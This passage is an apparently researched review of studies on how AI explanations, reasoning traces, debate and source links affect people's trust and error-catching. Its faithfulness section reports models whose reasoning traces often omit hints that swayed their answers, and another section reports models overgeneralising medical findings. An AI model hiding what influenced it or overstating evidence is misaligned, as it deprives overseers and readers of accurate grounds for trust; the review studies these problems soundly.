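In their first human study, participants acted as educators. They read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the level GPT-4 had aimed for. The majority judgment matched the intended level for about 50% of the answers, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants judged most answers to be high-school level, regardless of the intended level. For comparison, the researchers searched the web for suitable answers to 40 questions, using sources that ranged from the "Explain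 Like I'm Five" forum to journal articles. Participants' judgments matched the intended level for 79% of these answers.

In the second study, participants judged answers for themselves, counting an answer as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to them and connected it to something they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's answers did about 20% worse, in relative terms, than answers people had found on the web. The results were especially poor for physics graduates, who got an informative answer at their own level from GPT-4 for only 19% of the questions. The study used only GPT-4 answers that had passed the first test, so a random sample might have done even worse.

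In both studies, people judged answers only from GPT-4, which is now old. Joshi and colleagues also scored three small open models with automatic readability measures, and those models' answers for different levels tended to overlap too. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but again with automatic measures. Each model wrote five versions of its answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

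The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for 46% of the questions. Five versions in random order would show that pattern less than 1% of the time, so the model can clearly distinguish the levels. But for more than half of the questions, at least one step went in the wrong direction. This is partly because of the levels themselves, since it is hard to say how an answer for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher. When the levels ran from a child to an expert, the same model got the order right for 80% of the questions.

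All models were much better at making the text longer. DeepSeek-V3.1 increased the length at every step for 99% of the questions, but it increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 18%. Length is a poor guide to difficulty because a simpler version may be longer if it explains its terms.

*Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested whether people could tell which audience an explanation of an AI planner's plan was written for. Participants recognised explanations for domain experts 55% of the time, those for AI experts 44% of the time, and those for non-experts 36.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that the plans were full of terms like "Pareto optimality", which stayed technical however the model phrased the rest.

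### When the system misjudges the reader

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, looked for mismatches between the user's expertise and the chatbot's in 25,033 everyday conversations in English with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated the expertise that each showed. A language model also estimated the user's satisfaction from the text, on a scale from −100 to 100.

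Copilot replied at a proficient or expert level in 77% of the conversations, although 64% of the users came across as novices. Estimated satisfaction dropped when its replies fell below the user's level, and turned negative once the user was one level above the chatbot. The correlation between this gap and satisfaction was moderate for complex tasks (−0.29) and almost absent for simple ones (−0.04).

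Replies above the user's level had no such drawback. Satisfaction tended to be higher with proficient or expert replies, even among novices, although novices wrote more when the chatbot replied at something like their own level. The novices' satisfaction is in tension with the expertise reversal effect, which predicts that novices learn less from a text that assumes too much knowledge. Perhaps they were satisfied without understanding the replies. In Ehsan and colleagues' robot study, some of the crowdworkers took their own confusion as a sign of the robot's intelligence.

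A more mundane explanation is that the rating model gives bad replies low scores for both expertise and satisfaction, whoever the user is. Palta and colleagues note that their results are only correlations. But if the pattern is real, a company that tunes its chatbot for satisfaction will push it towards answers that are too advanced for novices.

A system that sees only the question can easily underestimate the reader's expertise. In Park and colleagues' study, a self-described expert asked to be told "everything that you know" about two scheduling methods. The model guessed from the words alone that this was a novice who wanted an overview, but it guessed expert when given the typing data. Even so, the full system was much worse at recognising experts than novices, scoring 0.43 for experts and 0.86 for novices on a measure where 1 is perfect. Only 45 questions came from self-described experts,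 so the score for experts is a rough estimate.

A system that uses typing data to judge a reader's knowledge could underestimate people who type slowly because of tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. Typing rhythm also differs enough between people that it can help identify them, and Park and colleagues suggest keeping the data on the user's device.

### What gets lost in simplification

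A model that judges the reader's level correctly can still change an answer's meaning when rewriting it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning the finding into a recommendation.

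One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a general assurance of safety.

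DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalised. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries from the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*.

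Some of these changes, such as replacing "coffee did not increase" with "coffee does not increase", will mislead few people. Peters and Chin-Yee also asked for summaries rather than versions for lay readers, so their figures don't measure tailoring directly, and they don't cover current models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives some reason to think the tendency persists in newer models. In that study, language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5, unlike people, preferred such statements for reporting science.

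A simplified text from Guidroz and colleagues' experiment shows how a comprehension test can miss such a change. Google's researchers had refined their system over 824 rounds, using an automatic check that broke each original into separate claims and looked for them in the rewrite. One original called a lung disease "increasingly recognized", which means that doctors are noticing it more, but the rewrite said it was "becoming more common". The same passage produced the largest gain in the experiment, 38 percentage points, but the question was about what the disease does to the lungs, so it didn't test the claim that the rewrite got wrong.

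Satisfaction ratings can miss errors in the same way. A novice in Park and colleagues' study asked what molecular symmetry means. Both the tailored and untailored answers compared it to a butterfly's matching wings, then described the water molecule as not quite symmetric because it is bent. The two halves of a water molecule do mirror each other, like a butterfly's wings, so the student could prefer either answer and still come away with the wrong idea.

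### Letting readers set the level

A system can let readers choose the level of an answer instead of guessing it for them. Panigrahi and August built a chat interface with a five-notch slider under each answer. Moving the slider swaps in a simpler or more complex version and highlights the sentences that changed substantially. They tried it with 16 people, mostly researchers and others with a scientific background, who used both the slider and an ordinary chatbot to explore unfamiliar topics.

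Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the flexibility. With the ordinary chatbot, seven typed out the level they wanted, including four who had not yet seen the slider. The main complaint was that neighbouring slider notches were too alike, which fits the uneven steps in the automatic tests. The study collected impressions and did not test whether anyone understood more or caught more errors.

A slider doesn't need keystroke records, and it lets the same person read one answer as a novice and the next as an expert. Readers can also raise the level to see what the simple version skipped, much as layered intelligence reports let an officer go from a summary to the underlying detail. But readers must first suspect that something is missing, and a smooth, simple answer gives them little reason to.

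The interface could tell readers what an explanation leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested this with feature attribution explanations. When a chatbot told people what the explanation did not cover, they rated the explanation as less detailed, although nothing had been removed from it. The rating recovered when the chatbot also supplied some of the missing information. A company that looked only at its ratings might therefore remove a useful warning, when it would be better to put the missing detail one click away.

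Some details should appear at every slider setting. A pharmacy customer who picks the simplest one still needs to know that paracetamol has a maximum daily dose.

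## Showing a model's reasoning to people who cannot solve the problem

Readers can understand an answer without knowing whether it is right. Showing them the model's reasoning may help, because someone who couldn't solve a problem might still notice a gap in the reasoning. But the reasoning could also make a wrong answer look well founded.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that shows its full reasoning trace. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants first said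 whether they could solve the problem, then judged whether the AI's answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw the answer and a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 250 words. The fourth read a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth read reasons why the answer might be correct, followed by reasons why it might not be. DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations for the fourth and fifth groups from the question and the answer alone.

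One problem is to evaluate an integral, and R1 correctly answers π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 derives a symmetry rule, doubts it, derives it again, and ends by working out how to format the letter "A". The one-sided explanation presents the same calculation in textbook order. The argument against the answer lists mistakes that would have changed it. For example, getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. The reader then knows which part to check, but still has to be able to work it out.

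| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

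Average accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

"False trust", a measure devised by Palod and colleagues, is the share of the answers a participant accepted that were wrong. Someone who accepted all eight answers would have a false trust of 50%, so the answer-only group's 47.3% is close to what blind acceptance would give. The measure doesn't count right answers that people reject. It also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so these figures don't apply to an AI with a different error rate.

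### Whether the traces persuaded or informed

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the answer alone, and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If traces were only persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too. Palod and colleagues conclude the same about one-sided explanations, where the description fits a little better, because these raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points. However, they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points.

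Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In their table, however, false trust is highest with the answer alone. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but they recruited all five groups in the same way.

The sample is too small to establish the opposite conclusion either. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, and probably more, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The trace's effect on right answers barely exceeds that margin, and it is the largest of several differences, any of which could be large by chance. The main evidence for giving arguments on both sides is a 7.3-point fall in wrong answers accepted, which is well within the margin. Confirming a fall of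 that size would take roughly 180 people per group. The results section reports no significance tests.

Other studies support the idea that explanations persuade people. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, though adding sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that people who agreed more caught fewer errors.

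How well language-model explanations help people catch errors seems to depend a good deal on the task. Cohen and colleagues found that such explanations helped with law-school logic questions, and they also compared formats on visual puzzles with another 100 people. On the puzzles, people shown language-model explanations often accepted right answers (84.2%) but had the lowest correction rate of any format (16.2%), although the differences between formats could be due to chance. A paragraph about a grid of shapes is probably harder to check than a verbal argument.

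### How much reasoning a reader can check

The length and layout of the reasoning also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors in reasoning about school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles, presented in six formats. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some of it.

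| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Lim and colleagues asked participants which format made errors easiest to locate. Participants most often named the series of smaller questions, which was among the worst formats for finding errors and the one where they raised the most false alarms. The numbers are small, and the formats differed in length and wording as well as structure. Still, the result is another reason not to choose an explanation by asking users which they like.

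The good result for plain reasoning comes from short traces, which averaged about four steps in this experiment. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) report in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that a small reasoning model wrote hundreds of steps on maths problems, and sometimes more than a thousand. Nobody can check a trace that long as closely as one with four steps, which is a good reason to use summaries if they keep the step that went wrong.

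### How familiarity changed the results

Palod and colleagues also split their results by what participants had said about each problem before seeing the AI's answer. The table gives the accuracy of the participants' judgements, with false trust in brackets.

| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
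| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew a problem well hardly needed an explanation, since they could compare the AI's answer with their own. They were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 79.2% with a summary, which also gave them the lowest false trust in the table. For people who thought they might solve the problem given time, the summary was the least useful explanation, with 51.8% accuracy, possibly because it names the method but skips the calculation. People who half remember the method may be reassured by recognising its name, even though they can't fill in the calculation as someone who knows the method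 can.

Palod and colleagues write that arguments for and against an answer help most when people aren't confident of solving the problem. This holds for people who might have solved it given time, but among those who said they couldn't solve it at all, the full trace did slightly better on both measures. The one-sided explanation did worst of the four for this group, and more than half of the answers they accepted after reading it were wrong.

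These findings are tentative. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind each figure, but 7 out of 11 is 63.6% and 8 out of 13 is 61.5%, so some of the figures for people who knew the answer may be based on about a dozen judgements. The pattern for summaries is worth testing again because many people now see summaries.

### Which explanations people found helpful

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. This ranking is close to the reverse of what one would expect, because the one-sided explanations came from a different model that had no access to R1's reasoning and so couldn't show how R1 reached its answer.

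The ratings also give the best evidence for Palod and colleagues' worry about persuasion. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Calculating from the published percentages, the AI was right in about 55% of the cases with a helpful trace and 44% of those with an unhelpful one. Participants therefore gave a trace's apparent helpfulness much more weight than its weak link to correctness justified. As a result, they judged the answer correctly less often after a trace they found helpful (55.8%) than after one they didn't (66.7%).

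### Arguments for and against the answer

Showing arguments against the answer as well as for it is meant to counter this by giving readers a reason to doubt it. In the exam experiment, readers shown both sides did about as well overall as readers shown the full trace, but they accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9% against 54.0%) and fewer right ones (67.7% against 75.0%).

Which is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these acceptance rates held for an AI that gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, readers who saw both sides would accept about 4 fewer wrong answers than readers of the trace, but reject about 70 more right ones. That could be worthwhile for medical advice but would not be for homework help.

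Research on AI debate tests the same idea on a larger scale. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and reply to each other, and a person decides which is right. AI safety researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Studies usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong, which resembles a one-sided explanation.

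In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. A single adviser didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

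The rise is statistically significant, but it started from a low base, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. People's confidence after reading a debate was fairly informative. Accuracy was 61.3% among all participants who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, and 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Taking a majority vote among several readers also improved accuracy, but group discussion added nothing.

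In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. People who distrusted the scientific consensus gained as much as those who accepted it. A single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

These results make it more likely that the advantage in the exam experiment was real, but a debate differs from two lists of reasons. Each debater has to answer the other's points, and one of them always defends the truth. In the exam experiment, one model wrote both lists, and nothing ensured that the list against a wrong answer contained the actual mistake.

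### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Unlike the exam-takers, people at work often have knowledge of their own to bring to the problem. For example, a pharmacist may know that a customer drinks heavily, which makes paracetamol riskier, when nobody has told the AI assistant. The pharmacist should then give the AI's advice less weight, however good its reasoning looks.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5, and a formula that weighted personality fit more heavily than education or experience determined who was a good hire. Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions. For each new candidate, they made an initial choice, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final choice. They received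 a small payment for each correct decision.

In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI had information about the candidate's personality fit. In the next 20, the participants had this information, and the researchers told them that the AI still didn't. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The other two also saw its reasoning, one in a brief version and the other in an extensive one. The researchers had condensed the original reasoning to resemble what commercial chatbots display.

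| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | Accuracy gained from the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People relied less on the AI when they had knowledge it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less. Agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning, and by 8.7 and 9.0 points in the two groups that saw it. The extra knowledge still made every group much more accurate, but the gain was smaller for people who saw reasoning, an effect Chen and colleagues call crowding out. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to agreement, so shortening it wouldn't solve the problem.

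The effect is real but modest, since people who saw reasoning kept between 82% and 89% of the benefit. Part of the loss may come from how the researchers measured the gain, which is the difference between the two halves of the experiment. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when relying on the AI was sensible. That higher starting point would shrink the gain even if nobody ignored their own knowledge. The rise in agreement in the second half is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two halves.

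The design rules out some simpler explanations. Participants committed to their own choice before seeing the AI's, so they weren't just avoiding the effort of deciding. They also knew exactly what the AI was missing. Real experts might hold on to their own knowledge more firmly than online participants who had learned a made-up formula minutes earlier. But Chen and colleagues point out that experts could instead be more easily swayed if the AI's reasoning uses their field's jargon.

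### Testing whether a trace is faithful

This section has so far covered how traces affect readers. Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question, and researchers have several ways of testing it.

The best-known test of whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful is the hint test, which Yanda Chen and colleagues ran on two reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their experiment and extends it to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches for which it does.

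Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Young found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 69.7% overall. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was looser, and the model may have changed. Two scoring methods gave 69.7% and 82.6% on the same set of switches. The hint test also covers only one influence, so a trace that mentions the professor can pass even if it is wrong about everything else.

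A different approach is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct traces from small models, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step didn't determine it. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. When Jia and Mu planted the same kind of numerical error in harder arithmetic, the model got the answer wrong in 64.5% of cases.

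Finding a mistake in the trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong when the question is easy, because the model may have reached the right answer anyway. It is stronger evidence on a hard question, but the reader is less likely to spot the mistake. Jia and Mu note that their test shows how far the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they match the computation inside the model. They also tested a version of DeepSeek R1, which was much less likely to carry the error forward, so the result may not hold for larger reasoning models.

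Du and colleagues measured the importance of each step without changing its text. They stopped a trace after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. A step matters if it changes how often the model arrives at its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked nearly identical because both began by mentioning a possible error. One made no difference, but the other identified a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

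Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps by reading the trace. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. The judges were models, so this doesn't directly show that people would fail too, but people do seem to find the task difficult. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer, even in traces of about four steps.

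*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test of the reasons given in a trace. The researcher changes the facts that decided the answer according to the trace, and checks whether the answer changes as the trace implies. For example, if the pharmacy assistant's trace gives lisinopril as the reason for ruling out ibuprofen, the assistant should allow ibuprofen for an otherwise identical customer who doesn't take lisinopril. This is perhaps the most useful of these tests for a domain expert, who can run it by asking a second question and needs no access to the model.

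### What users see instead of the full trace

Researchers usually test full traces, but many users never see one. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interface showed users a summary of the model's reasoning in March 2026, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show what seem to be summaries.

A summary is easier to read, but it adds another step where information can be lost. Young's results show how much can be lost between a trace and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93.0% of traces and no answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply could omit the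 hint without hiding anything.

A company's summaries of a model's reasoning might preserve more of it than final answers do. The company could check by running the hint test on its own product and counting how many of the acknowledgements in the full trace also appear in the summary that users read.

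## Putting sources and evidence beside an answer

A link or a quoted passage lets readers compare an answer with something the model didn't write, so they don't have to judge the model's reasoning. This only works if they open the source, understand it and act on what they find, and many people don't open it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people deal with AI errors. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. So when showing a source reduces overreliance, it is often unclear whether anybody read the source.

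### Links below the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded both what people decided and whether they opened the sources. They gave 308 US adults eight trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

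| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Average accuracy is calculated here from the other two columns.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

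The scores are low partly because of the questions. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, presumably because the wrong ones sounded more likely. As with the exam answers, the best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, these acceptance rates would mean that people judged about 77% of its answers correctly with explanations and links and 71% with links alone, although they would miss more errors when they had explanations too.

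Readers could catch errors in some of Theta's explanations from the text alone. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions evidently helped, but most readers missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which arose in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

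### Checking, or the look of a source

When an answer had links, participants opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the type of answer. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them.

People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when they had no links. Even when they opened a link, they accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

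Links raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 8 percentage points. By a rough estimate, a little over half of that rise came from people checking the links, which they did in a quarter of cases, and the rest came from cases in which they left the links closed. This estimate assumes that people who open links would otherwise have done no better than anyone else, but they may be more careful. The improvement among people who left the links closed is also small enough to be due to chance.

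*Show me the evidence* proposes a different explanation for Kim and colleagues' result. Since so few participants opened the links, the benefit may have come mostly from the linked sources' credibility rather than their content. But if the links had only made answers look more credible, participants should have accepted more of the wrong ones too, and they accepted fewer. Checking seems the better explanation for at least part of the effect.

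When Theta's answers were wrong, however, adding links alone did raise participants' confidence in their own decision, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Their average rating of how well Theta had justified its wrong answers also rose, from 2.81 to 3.90. One participant called the absence of links "a red flag". A company could get these higher ratings with links that nobody opened or that didn't support the answer.

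People check sources more when somebody is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud on video calls while they answered questions with ChatGPT. They opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they noticed the mistake by checking the sources. Participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

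### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence*, by Warren and colleagues, reports a study of 208 crowdworkers, none of them recruited as fact-checkers. Participants saw eight claims that professional fact-checking sites had investigated. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for how certain it was. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict from two boxes on the same screen. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable.

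The three groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One claim, which the AI judged false with 31% certainty, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The first group read a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. The second read an explanation of the verdict, which quoted the evidence that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed phrases in the evidence that agreed with the claim or conflicted with it.

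The uncertainty explanation wrongly counted the words "never generate" as support for the claim. They came from a headline denying that a professor had said so, and readers could find the mistake by opening the evidence.

Warren and colleagues began their pilot by asking people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The first three participants mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task. In the main experiment, people had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The results therefore show how people judge an AI's verdict when the task directs their attention to it. People might have used the AI much less if they had been asked to settle the claims themselves.

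| | Verdict repeated | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Decisions based partly on the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The second and third rows rely on what participants said they had used, and they could name more than one thing.

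Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants who were given a real explanation opened less of the evidence, perhaps because the explanation already quoted the parts they needed. Some used the explanation and the evidence together. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic".

Explanations had no clear effect on reliance. People who read an explanation of the verdict used slightly more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. Average accuracy was between 68% and 70% in all three groups if "do more research" counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict. That count is generous, since a person can ask for more research without noticing anything wrong.

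Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully whatever explanation they saw. The experiment can't establish this because it had no group without the evidence, so nobody can say how much the evidence improved people's decisions. It does show that many people will open evidence under some conditions.

Warren and colleagues think the convenience of the boxes mattered, since Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page to read a source. They also think fact-checking may have seemed more serious than trivia, though they note that high stakes alone aren't enough, because people opened only about 7% of the links in an earlier experiment on health questions. Warren and colleagues' instructions may also have had an effect, because they told participants to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims. A fair test of convenience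 would give the same people the same task and change only where the evidence appears.

Participants wanted to see the source names. Some said they couldn't fully trust evidence without knowing where it came from, and tried to work out its origin from the format and wording. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable. Ehsan and colleagues found a similar faith in numbers among AI students.

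People who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The paper also reports that trust correlated positively with following the AI's verdicts across all participants, but negatively within each of the three groups. Average trust was so similar in all three groups that at least one of these correlations must be a mistake.

### Passages compared with a written explanation

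Many people never open a source, so the effect of reading one is easier to see in an experiment limited to people who did. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment with 162 members of the US public. An AI had filled in a table about three popular science articles on threatened animals, with entries such as study location and main finding. About 30% of the entries were wrong. Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect.

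One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked because their words matched the entry, and the last saw an explanation written by a language model. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have used this material, so we can't tell from the results how many people would normally use it.

| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
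|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right entries accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows are approximate. They follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

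Overall accuracy differed too little between the groups to rule out chance, and people who read the explanation spent about 20 seconds less per entry than people who read the full article. But they caught only about half as many errors as people who read the passages. This gap hardly shows in overall accuracy because most of the entries were right.

Readers of the explanations also trusted the AI that filled in the table more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among readers of the full article and 4.3 among readers of the passages. But they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

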